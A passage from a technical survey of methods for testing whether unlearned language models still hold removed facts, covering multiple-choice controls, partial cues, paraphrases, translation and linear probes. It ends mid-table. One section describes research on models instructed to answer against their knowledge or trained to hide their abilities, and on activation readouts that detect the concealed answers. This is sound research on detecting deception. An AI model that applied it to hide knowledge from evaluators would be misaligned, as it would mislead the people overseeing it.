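After unlearning with WHP+, the model said yes to every wrong answer, so its yes/no responses contain no information about what it knows. Its results on the right answers alone would misleadingly suggest that recognition was untouched. Sun and colleagues found that the tendency to say yes to wrong answers grew stronger as WHP+ became more effective on open questions (the correlation was 0.84). The multiple-choice score is better evidence of residual knowledge, since guessing would yield 20 per cent. It ranged from 18 per cent for one pair of people to 72 per cent for another,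 for which the original model had scored only 49 per cent.

DF-MCQ trains a model to score close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, and the model did so even on questions that weren't used in training. The effect also carried over to the yes/no format, where the model was almost as uncertain as possible. It answered yes for right answers somewhat more often than for wrong ones, but the test included only 23 right answers, too few to establish that any recognition remained.

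At the end of each round of training, Sun and colleagues asked the model for a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate so that the model would refuse. A high refusal rate on open questions was therefore partly a result of this tuning, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems.

The probabilities of the options may also be too even. The average uncertainty over the options was 1.61 for all five pairs of people, which is the maximum for five options. A model that had never been trained on text about Wattenbach would probably still give a German town a higher probability than a Chinese one because of his name. Sun and colleagues define the target as the uncertainty of such a model, but they did not train one for comparison. A tester might also infer from perfectly even probabilities that the developer had tried to remove knowledge of this person.

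Sun and colleagues found that how evenly the model spread its probabilities depended on the person and not on the question format, and they take this as evidence of real removal. The same pattern would appear if the model had learned to spread its probabilities evenly whenever the person's name appeared in a question. Questions that describe Wattenbach without naming him could help distinguish the two explanations, as could a test of how quickly the model relearns the facts. Once a developer has trained the model on recognition, a recognition test cannot distinguish them, because the score would be near chance under either explanation.

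Both methods also impaired related knowledge. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about other things mentioned in the same Wikipedia articles fell from 76.7 per cent to 63.2 per cent with DF-MCQ and to 73.1 per cent with WHP+.

### Right choices without knowledge of the fact

Clues in the question and options can lead a model to the right answer. Joshi and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that had never been trained on anything about a set of invented authors. It still answered questions about them correctly 59 per cent of the time with four options and 72 per cent with two. One question asks where an author called Hina Ameen was born and offers Tokyo, Rome, Sydney and Karachi. The name alone suggests Karachi.

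One control is to show the options without the question. If a model still scores above chance, something in the options must give the answer away, such as a correct option that is longer or more precise than the others. *Deep Ignorance* provides biology questions that resist such shortcuts. But this control would miss the clue in Hina Ameen's name, because the name is in the question. Comparison with a never-trained model accounts for both kinds of clue and for anything the model can work out from general knowledge.

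Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, and trained reference models on the retained questions only. The reference for their main model still answered 81 per cent of the forget-set questions correctly on one benchmark and 77 per cent on another. The model trained on those questions scored 99 and 95 per cent. An unlearned model that scored 80 per cent would therefore have lost about as much as it should.

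A model's preference for one option position can also produce correct answers in a forced-choice test. Evaluators can detect this by reordering the options. Paul and colleagues tested ten four-option questions in all 24 orders. Before unlearning, the model answered 94.6 per cent of the 240 versions correctly, which rules out a fixed preference. After unlearning, it answered 47.5 per cent correctly, and accuracy fell at every position. This drop was much larger than in their main results, so the ten questions may not be typical.

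Results from shuffled options need careful interpretation. Khan and colleagues trained some models with the options in varying order and later reordered the options in questions those models had apparently forgotten. The unlearned models answered 25 per cent of the reordered questions correctly, compared with 6 per cent for the reference. These figures seem to cover only questions that a model had failed in their original order, since the reference answered 82 per cent of the whole forget set correctly. Khan and colleagues conclude that forgotten answers can remain recoverable, but a damaged model that chose letters without regard to the options' content would also get about a quarter of reordered four-option questions right. The reference might have scored lower because it chose the same wrong answer wherever it appeared.

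Reordered copies of the same question can also end up in both the forget set and the retain set. MMBench, one of the two benchmarks, contains 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats questions with the options in new positions. Khan and colleagues found that a random split puts copies of about half the forget-set questions in the retain set. A developer using that split would train the model to keep answers it was supposed to forget.

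Guessing accounts for part of most multiple-choice scores. After unlearning with WHP+, the model answered 36.7 per cent of five-option questions correctly. The earlier correction for guessing reduces this to about 21 per cent, compared with 68 per cent before unlearning.

### Wrong choices without removal

Badly formatted replies can make a model seem to have forgotten facts, as in the earlier experiment on medical fine-tuning, but they can also hide forgetting. Khan and colleagues tested a scorer that accepted any reply containing the correct letter. It gave one NPO model 90 per cent because the model had begun to list several letters in each reply. The score was 67 per cent when they used only the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability.

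They also tried the lenient scorer on prompts without the options. The untrained model scored 87 per cent when the scorer was set to match the correct letter and 84 per cent when it was set to match a wrong one, so the scores were almost meaningless. This check, which they call a placebo, requires no further training and would expose the same fault in other evaluations.

Constraining the reply can also lower the score. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* compared ordinary questions with ones the model had to answer in a different language from the question. Under this constraint, the models produced fewer of the forgotten facts, but also fewer of the retained ones. Without the retained facts as a control, the evaluators might have attributed the whole drop to unlearning, when the instruction caused part of it.

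Counting refusals as wrong answers can make refusal training look like knowledge removal. Sun and colleagues dealt with this by requiring a yes or no. Another approach is to ignore the reply and compare the probabilities of the option letters. This works less well if the model no longer treats the letters as possible replies, which NPO's low scores for all four letters suggest can happen.

General damage is the most serious source of false forgetting because it lowers scores on every format, which makes the formats appear to agree. For example, when Paul and colleagues used NPO to unlearn one set of questions about retracted papers in Llama 3, accuracy fell from 84.6 to 33.1 per cent on those questions and from 76.2 to 12.8 per cent on held-out questions about the same claims. Accuracy should fall on both sets if the claims are gone. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 64.8 to 51.1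 per cent, and its accuracy on claims from other papers, which it was meant to keep, fell from 83.7 to 66.2 per cent.

Khan and colleagues measured the problem across 234 unlearned models, using six methods at three learning rates. They classed 64 models as collapsed because they answered fewer than 70 per cent of the retained questions correctly. Among the other 170, models with lower forget-set scores generally had scores closer to those of the reference. Among the collapsed models, those with the lowest forget-set scores were the furthest from the reference. For the main model, training on randomly chosen wrong answers gave the lowest forget-set score at every learning rate. At the highest rate, this method also produced scores further from the reference than any other method did, so ranking by forgetting alone would have put the most damaged model first.

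Open questions can expose this damage if evaluators record what the model writes as well as whether it is correct. *RA²* (2026) counts replies that are empty, extremely short or highly repetitive, and reports that gradient ascent and gradient difference produced degenerate text throughout its test. Joshi and colleagues' reading-comprehension items provide another check. A model that has lost only the facts about an author should still be able to find them in a passage, so failure on these items suggests a loss of general ability.

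## What do fill-in-the-blank tests and partial cues reveal?

A cloze probe gives a model the sentence around an answer and has it fill in the gap. It provides more help than an open question but less than a multiple-choice question, which includes the answer among its options. Researchers can also add part of the answer. To test for knowledge of the invented drug Hoibalbali, they could have a model continue the words "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", or the same words followed by "Ho". A model that succeeds only with the longer prompt may have kept knowledge that an open question would miss, unless the extra letters made the answer easy to guess.

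### Two ways to score a blank

The evaluator can let the model fill in the blank and check whether the answer is right, which is close to a recall test. The evaluator can also put each candidate answer in the blank and measure the probability the model gives it. This is closer to forced choice, although the model never sees the candidates side by side.

Candidates of different lengths are hard to compare. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long names tend to lose. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *μ²-Bench*, correct for length with this score:

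P(answer | question)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, so the score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This score has its own bias, toward names whose later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose one name has four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and another has two with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3. The shorter name is about twice as probable overall (0.015 against 0.007), but the longer one has the higher mean (0.29 against 0.12) because its last three tokens are highly probable once the model has produced the first.

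Hwang and colleagues scored the same unlearned models by probability and by written answers, using questions instead of blanks. They taught the models facts about 200 invented people in four languages, then tried to remove the facts about some of these people. A second model judged whether each written answer meant the same as the right one. The table shows the scores before and after NPO targeted two of the people.

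| Model | Script of the training languages | Probability score (%) | Written answers judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Latin | 99.99 → 47.89 | 100 → 83.12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Non-Latin | 99.99 → 55.04 | 100 → 80.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Latin | 99.90 → 53.51 | 100 → 56.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Non-Latin | 99.70 → 38.98 | 99.38 → 8.75 |

Gemma's probability score roughly halved, but the model still wrote at least four out of five answers correctly. An answer can lose much of its probability and still be the most likely one. In the last row, Qwen now got almost everything wrong but still had a probability score of 39 per cent. The score covers every word of the answer, including ordinary words that can be predicted without the fact, so 39 per cent does not necessarily mean that some of the knowledge remains.

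Written answers can also mislead. One unlearned model replied in English but gave the key word as "lobos", Spanish for "wolves". A scorer that looked for the English word would have counted the fact as forgotten.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, measured how much a small cue helps models that have not undergone unlearning. They asked 16 open models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters factual questions from three English question sets. Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once with the first token of the right answer supplied at the start of its reply. The main results exclude single-token answers, for which the cue would be the whole answer.

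The cue corrected between 21.6 and 48.6 per cent of the errors, depending on the model, but it also made some correct answers wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 46.3 per cent of the errors and made 5.5 per cent of the correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 62 to about 76 per cent. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue still corrected between 40 and 50 per cent of the errors in all but the three weakest models.

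Starting the reply for the model did not produce this gain by itself. A random token in the same position lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 percentage points. In further checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference.

Many of these answers seem to go wrong at the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty was highest there, and supplying that token corrected more errors than all longer beginnings combined. Even when the cue was the whole answer, the models failed on 7 to 14 per cent of questions, sometimes because they kept writing and turned "Cow" into "Cowpox".

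Sok and colleagues modelled the test on experiments with people in a tip-of-the-tongue state, who cannot produce a word they know but can often report its meaning or first letter. Roger Brown and David McNeill began studying this state experimentally in 1966, and later researchers found that the most effective partial cue was hearing the word's first sound. One explanation is that the person still has both the word's meaning and its sound, but the connection between them has become too weak. Sok and colleagues draw only an analogy and do not claim that models and people share a mechanism. Their procedure also differs because the models received the cue on every question, even when they showed no sign of nearly knowing the answer.

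### Does the cue give the answer away?

A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris without knowing the fact. A token can also be a whole word, which reveals much more than a first sound. Results in other languages suggest that the amount of information in the cue matters. The cue helped less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, than in Chinese, where a single character narrows the answer much more.

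Sok and colleagues therefore checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a cue. They gave each model 16 attempts at every question, with step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at least once on 77 per cent of the errors that the cue had corrected. Its success rate on all errors was 59 per cent, which implies about 43 per cent for those the cue had not corrected. The corresponding figures for the 70-billion-parameter version are 62 and 34 per cent. The cue therefore tends to help with answers that the model can sometimes find without it. But a cue and 16 attempts would both also help a model guess an easy answer, so these results do not rule out guessing.

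A further experiment, the crossed-cue control, compares a correct start with a wrong one that gives away about as much. It used questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely choices:

1. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places.
2. They gave each question its own correct first token and, separately, its partner's. The Olympic question might receive the start of "Paris" and then the start of "London".
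3. They kept the pairs in which the model had considered the two starts about equally likely, within a factor of 2.7.
4. They measured how confidently the model continued from each start.

Every token served as the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for another. This kept tokens that are easy to continue whatever the question, such as "Leon" in "Leonardo", from biasing the comparison between right and wrong cues.

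The four models in this experiment continued more confidently from the correct start than from the wrong one in 60.0 to 66.7 per cent of cases, where chance is 50. How often they changed their answers did not show which start was correct. Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer 74 per cent of the time after the correct start and 78 per cent after the wrong one.

The preference is well above chance but modest. With the earlier correction for guessing, it is consistent with the models recognising between a fifth and a third of the correct starts and having no preference otherwise. The matching was also fairly coarse, with only seven types of answer. A question about a Russian novelist might make a Russian-looking start more likely, just as the name Hina Ameen did for Karachi. The preference held when Sok and colleagues used finer types with Llama 3.1 8B, which makes this explanation less likely.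 A comparison with a model never trained on the facts would be a stronger test.

The models could recognise a correct start without being able to find it themselves. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it usually remained more confident in its own wrong start than in the right one.

### Restoring the sentence around the answer

A sentence frame contains none of the answer, so it gives much less away. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* used one in the experiment on the Kuwaiti author's name. The frame only repeated the birthplace and date from the question, and with it the model produced about nine in ten of the forgotten names. The researchers counted only complete, exact names. They did not report how a model never trained on the names would do with the same frame, but it would be very unlikely to guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in full. The test used name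 questions about only ten authors.

To explain the result, the researchers divided each reply into the frame and the name, and compared the model's average prediction error on each. During unlearning, the error on the frame grew faster than the error on the name. TOFU's questions about names are worded much alike, and so are the answers. Unlearning therefore trained the model against the same few phrases repeatedly and had less effect on each individual name.

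The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. The frame recovered 30 per cent of the names after 25 steps and none at later checkpoints. The high recovery rate is thus partly due to TOFU's uniform wording, and may not apply to facts that a model learned from varied text.

Further training produced a similar pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on questions asking for other authors' names, it recovered 80 per cent of the forgotten names within 23 steps. Fine-tuning on other facts about the forgotten authors recovered none, even though those sentences contained the names. The researchers conclude that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. But the order of information within each sentence could also have contributed. A sentence such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City" puts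 the name first, and models that learn a fact in that order have trouble recalling the name from the birthplace.

### New phrasings of the same fact

An unlearned model can match a reference model that was never trained on a fact when tested with familiar wording, yet still retain that fact. Yang and Yeung (2026) demonstrated this in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* with nine small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, running the experiment five times on each. They trained every model on four invented facts to forget and four to keep, then built the reference by repeating the training without the facts to forget.

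Yang and Yeung first followed the common practice of comparing each unlearned model's predictions with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. They then took the models that passed and tested them on paraphrases used in neither.

On the new paraphrases, these models scored −2.82 nats relative to facts that no model had learned. Nats measure surprise, the negative natural logarithm of a probability. The negative score means that the models gave the right answers a higher probability than they would give unlearned facts, so they had kept some of the knowledge. The abstract describes the score as "-2.82 nats" below the never-learned level, which could look like a double negative, but Yang and Yeung's interpretation is clear. If the figure applies to whole answers, the models gave the right ones about 17 times the probability expected without the knowledge. If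 it is an average per token, the ratio would be larger for longer answers. Yang and Yeung do not specify which.

Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the result. Retraining the reference typically shifted an individual fact's score by less than one nat, though by up to about three in the noisiest model family. The −2.82 is an average over 948 measurements, with a confidence interval from −3.16 to −2.48.

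How well forgetting carried over to new phrasings depended on the unlearning method. In a statistical test on the paraphrases, 77 to 87 per cent of the models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or a method that restores the original model's predictions on the forget set showed retained knowledge. Forgetting carried over better with methods that subtract or mask weights, but these methods damaged the models' knowledge of facts they were supposed to keep.

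The same test failed on TOFU because its baseline is facts the models never learned. The models' surprisal was about 8 nats on new invented questions, but on TOFU's forgotten answers it was only 0.5 to 2 nats, even for the official reference model, which was never trained on those answers. Much of a TOFU answer is predictable from the style of the dataset, so the test gave a false positive for retained knowledge in every unlearned model. A list of unfamiliar facts therefore can't always replace a retrained reference model.

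### Translating the question

Translation replaces the wording but keeps the fact. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* scored models by comparing the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers. A model passed if its scores did not differ clearly from those of a never-trained reference (a p-value above 0.1). The Llama 3 model that unlearned in English failed only in Hindi's own script, with a p-value of 0.040, compared with 0.174 for Hindi in Roman letters. A model that unlearned in Hindi passed only in Hindi script, and its p-value in English was 0.002.

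The failure in Hindi script after English unlearning was narrow, since the p-value had been below 10⁻¹⁶ before unlearning. A low p-value shows only that the model differs from the reference, which could be due to damage rather than retained knowledge. After gradient ascent destroyed the same model's general abilities, its p-value in English was about 10⁻²². Unlearning in English reduced Llama 3's general score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so damage might explain some of the Hindi result. The cross-language tests used only one unlearning method.

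Hwang and colleagues found more transfer between languages, at least in the models' written answers. Qwen learned and then unlearned facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans. NPO reduced its correct answers from 100 to 57 per cent in those languages, and from 43 to 26 per cent in four languages not used in either stage. The relative falls were similar, at 43 and 39 per cent. But the probability score fell by 46 per cent in the training languages and only 24 per cent in the others. The scoring method can therefore affect whether forgetting appears to transfer.

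### Blanks, reversed questions and chains of facts

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tested real facts from Wikidata, a public database, in several question formats. If the fact to forget is who directed a film, a reversed question starts from the director, and a multi-step question might ask for the capital of the director's country. The researchers report that they used only direct questions for unlearning, but headings in their results suggest that some models were trained on fill-in-the-blank questions.

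The table shows the percentage of the right answer's wording that still appeared in the replies. UL-DPO is an unlearning method based on DPO.

| Model | Method | Direct question | Direct blank | Reversed question | Multi-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Before unlearning | 92.6 | 96.3 | 90.4 | 88.8 |
| | NPO | 36.5 | 42.7 | 79.1 | 59.4 |
| | UL-DPO | 37.2 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 62.0 |
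| Mistral 7B | Before unlearning | 74.7 | 71.6 | 63.6 | 41.8 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 3.2 | 67.8 | 22.2 |
| | NPO | 0.8 | 0.5 | 27.0 | 0.2 |

Fill-in-the-blank tests revealed much more than direct questions only for Llama with UL-DPO. Reversed questions revealed more than direct ones in every case. After gradient ascent, Mistral could answer almost no direct questions but did as well as before on reversed ones. This fits the earlier evidence that models may store the two directions of a fact separately. The multi-step results are harder to interpret because the answer is always a place or a language, so a model that had forgotten the director might still guess the country.

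Results on RWKU, a benchmark of facts about 200 real entities, show a clearer difference between blanks and questions. In these results, which Dahal and colleagues reproduce, training a model to refuse reduced its score on questions from 76.4 to 49.6 per cent, but its score on blanks only from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent. The model had presumably learned to refuse questions, and a sentence with a gap did not trigger the refusal.

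Dahal and colleagues also propose NEDS, a method that trains on related facts to protect them during unlearning. In their main results, Llama's answers to direct questions contained none of the correct wording after NEDS was applied. But in another experiment with the same model and benchmark, NEDS had an unlearning score of 0.062, where 1 is complete forgetting. That is slightly below the 0.074 reported for the model before unlearning. Dahal and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the evidence for the method is weak.

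### Is this encoding specificity?

These experiments support the conclusion that forgetting is often tied to particular wordings. To explain why only a matching first token helps, Sok and colleagues cite the encoding specificity principle, which holds that retrieval depends on how well a cue matches the original learning. This principle does not fully account for what happens after unlearning, because it implies that familiar phrasings should be the best cues. In Yang and Yeung's experiment, models that seemed to have forgotten when tested on familiar phrasings still showed the knowledge on new ones. A simpler explanation is that unlearning had suppressed the answer mainly in the phrasings used to train it. None of the experiments establishes that models and people share a mechanism.

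New wordings do not always expose suppressed knowledge either. Yang and Yeung lowered the scores of the answer tokens by a fixed amount in models that still contained the facts. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every output-only test in the set, including the one with new paraphrases. They conclude that detecting this kind of suppression requires retraining the model on the facts or examining its internals.

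## Can internal activations show knowledge that answers hide?

Some of Yang and Yeung's altered models passed every output-only test while still containing the facts. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) that no improvement to such tests could rule this out. Their proof starts with any model that appears to have forgotten something, and adds to one of its hidden layers all the features that the original model had before unlearning. The connections from these features to the output have a weight of zero, so the models with and without them give identical outputs for every input and get the same score on any test based on outputs. But someone who examined the activations could recover as much from the enlarged model as from the original.

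A simple real example is an image classifier with one output unit for each digit. If a developer deletes the unit for the digit 3, the network can never answer "3", but its hidden layers are unchanged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this deletion with 13 other ways of making a network forget the digit. Almost all of them reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6 per cent or less, so a test of outputs could not rank them. They did not test language models, and their proof establishes that hidden knowledge is possible but not that ordinary unlearning leaves it behind.

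Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, created a comparable case in two small language models. Kaleem taught each model the birth cities of 108 fictional people, then used NPO to make it forget 48 of them while keeping the lower layers frozen. Those layers still computed exactly what they had before, so the facts were certainly still there. When Kaleem compared each unlearned model's accuracy on those 48 people with that of a reference model trained without them, the AUC was only 0.51 to 0.58.

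The answer probabilities did differ. A GPT-2 model that had never learned the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9 nats, while two frozen-layer versions gave it −28 and −46. Never having learned where someone was born would not make the true city so improbable, so the difference reveals the intervention, but it does not show whether the knowledge survived.

### Training and testing a linear probe

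To look for knowledge inside a model, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input:

1. They run the model on many texts and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h.
2. They label each text, for example as true or false.
3. They fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that w·h + b is high for true texts and low for false ones. The model itself does not change.
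4. They test the probe on texts about facts that were not in its training data.

With more than two labels, the probe calculates one such sum for each and picks the label with the highest. Kaleem's probes chose among 12 birth cities. A probe learned from some of the people what the activations look like when the model processes the name of someone born in, for example, Paris, and was then tested on other people. On the reference model, the probe was right 10 per cent of the time, close to the 8 per cent expected from guessing. Probe scores distinguished the frozen-layer models from the reference with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.91, so the probes could detect facts that the answers did not reveal.

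A probe can score high even if the model lacks the knowledge, either because the probe is flexible enough to fit noise or because the wording of the texts reveals the labels. Researchers therefore train the probe on shuffled labels, which should reduce its score to chance, and compare the original probe with a classifier that receives only the text.

Probes also need a reference network that never trained on the removed knowledge, because a network can represent something it has never seen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a probe may pick out a forgotten digit because it resembles digits the network still knows. They trained five networks without any 3s and used the range of those networks' probe scores as the target. Deleting the output unit left the scores at their original level. Gradient-based methods left the digit easier to relearn than in the reference networks. Methods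 that cut directions out of the activations scored below the range, so they erased more than retraining would. None of the approximate methods fell within the range on every probe. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly reports that, in other image classifiers, several methods reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero but left the class easy for a linear probe to identify.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the activations. The extra features in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof are readable, yet the model doesn't use them. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change that signal. The probe's weights w define a direction in activation space. Researchers can remove that direction and see whether the model's answers get worse, or push the activations along it and see whether the answers change.

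### Facts that rank first but never appear

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which predates the reasoning experiments described earlier, used linear probes to test whether ordinary models know more facts than they express. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is the AUC for that question. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. If the best internal score ranks more pairs correctly than any external score, the paper calls the difference hidden knowledge.

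One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The table shows how well each score ranked these pairs for Gemma 2 9B.

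| Score | Type | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | External | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | External | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct when asked | External | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | Internal | 8 of 8 |

The full study by Gekhman and colleagues covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model judge them, and added the true answer if it was not among them. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model could answer, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each.

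The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score for every model and question type. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to judge an answer, so an ordinary recognition probe can recover part of what a model fails to produce.

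On 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A stricter count, which included only questions for which the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the true answer a probability below 0.01, was 7.2 per cent. A random score would rank the true answer above 100 wrong candidates only about 1 per cent of the time.

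Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21 to 24 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among those sampled.

The wording of the answers may have helped the probe. In its training data, every correct answer matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were unlikely answers sampled from the model. The true answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the test also came from the dataset. A classifier trained on the same answers without the activations would show how much the wording contributes.

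### Hidden knowledge or an extreme criterion?

This kind of control made a large difference in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026). When models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the answer text predicted correctness on new material at least as well as probes did. Probe accuracy in such a case is not evidence of hidden knowledge, because the text alone contains the clues.

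In their main experiment, they asked a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises, and the model could answer only "yes" or "no". Half of the conclusions did follow, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model said "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. A linear probe trained on arguments with other logical structures distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

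Most of this information was also available without a probe. The model's score for "yes" was almost always higher than its score for "no", but the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, and it gave an AUC of 0.89. In signal detection terms, the model had good sensitivity but an extremely lenient criterion. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold, accuracy rose to 81 per cent. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of the output scores.

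The measure Gekhman and colleagues used depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked. Adding the same amount to every score would not change that ranking, so an extreme criterion cannot explain the gap they found. But the experiment shows why an evaluator should compare a probe with the model's output probabilities as well as its final answers. If an unlearned model answers "no" to every statement about Hoibalbali, the knowledge may still be visible in the probability it assigns to "yes".

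### The Concealed Information Test in people

Investigators face a similar problem when a suspect denies knowing about a crime. In 1959, the psychologist David Lykken developed the Guilty Knowledge Test, now called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner asks a question, such as what colour the stolen bag was, and presents several answers, only one of which is right. *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* stresses that the test is meant to detect knowledge of the crime rather than lying.

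The examiner measures the body's reaction to each answer, such as changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. Someone who knows the details of the crime will recognise the right colour and tend to react more strongly to it, while an innocent person has no reason to react differently. The wrong answers serve as the control, so the examiner doesn't need to know how strongly the person reacts in general.

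The Concealed Information Test has performed well in laboratories. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes a meta-analysis of 80 studies with 5,198 participants, in which the average effect on skin conductance was 1.55 standard deviations overall and 2.1 in studies where participants had acted out a crime. According to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, the tests in that meta-analysis identified an average of 83 per cent of the people who had the knowledge and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of those who did not.

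Different measurements of the same person do not always give the same result. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test are less affected by depth*, had 20 people carry out a mock crime and tested them a week later. How deeply people had processed a detail affected their skin conductance more than their P300, an electrical response in the brain. A weak skin response might therefore mean that someone had paid little attention to a detail, not that they had no memory of it.

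### The same test for a model

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) of StackOne Technologies adapted this procedure to find answers that a model recognises but does not give. The method presents a question with its options and records the activations at the last token of each option. It then takes two steps.

The first step finds a "recognition direction", using questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to hide the answer. For each question, Dingeto subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from those for the correct one. The average of these differences is the direction:

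w = average over known questions of (x_correct − average x_wrong)

In the second step, the readout scores each option in a new question as x·w and picks the highest. Because it compares options within the same question, anything that affects them all equally cancels out, much as in the human test. Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it requires no separately trained honest model. It still uses the correct answers to some questions, but ten questions were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.82 on Gemma 2 9B.

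Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to answer contrary to what they knew. The readout identified the concealed correct answer with accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Recognition also remained high in most of the models trained to hide their abilities.

To check whether the models use this signal, Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations for a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when random directions were added. Adding the direction associated with writing the option's letter had no effect at the same position, so the recognition direction does not just encode the answer the model is about to give. The effect was smaller in Phi-4, at 12.2 per cent. These results are evidence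 that the direction can influence an answer, but they do not establish that the models need it, because Dingeto's separate test of removing it was inconclusive.

Unlearning had a very different effect from concealment. The table shows how accurately the readout identified correct answers to questions from WMDP.

| Model | Method | Before | After | Questions the model did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
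| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 | – |
| Zephyr 7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 | – |

For Gemma and Qwen, recognition fell to about the level for unknown questions. It fell less for Zephyr, whose NPO result Dingeto describes as partial. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity in Gemma, recognition also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology questions and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry questions.

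Dingeto concludes that the readout can distinguish concealed knowledge from erased knowledge, but this depends on how erasure is defined. Dingeto counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. Knowledge that returns after a little further training would therefore still count as erased, although this report would call it suppressed.

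RMU's low score is not very surprising, because RMU deliberately scrambles the activations at one layer, and the readout depends on activations in the middle of the network, where Dingeto found the signal to be strongest. The score confirms that the scrambling disrupted this signal, but it is little evidence of what remains in the weights. Questions that a model did not know are also not a reliable baseline for material it was never trained on, because the model may have learned something about them without learning enough to answer correctly.

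### A trace of memorised passages

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied passages that models can recite, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. For each passage, they wrote a control in the same style that the model had not memorised. The control for the licence begins "Permission is explicitly denied", where the licence grants permission. They trained a linear probe to tell memorised passages from controls. Each time, they left out one passage and its control, then tested the probe on that pair. To succeed, the probe had to find something that memorised passages have in common.

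A probe can also easily tell two similar texts apart for reasons unrelated to memory. Rupa and Andy therefore measured how well a probe separated two sets of unmemorised paraphrases and subtracted that accuracy as a baseline. The average difference was between 0.19 and 0.35 in three models. They call this shared trace a memorisation signature.

They then applied four existing unlearning methods to Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. In the table, "ability kept" is the original model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on other text divided by the unlearned model's, so 100 per cent means no damage. IDK is a form of refusal training.

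| Method | Fall in log-probability of memorised text (nats per token) | Ability kept (%) | Probe accuracy at the last layer |
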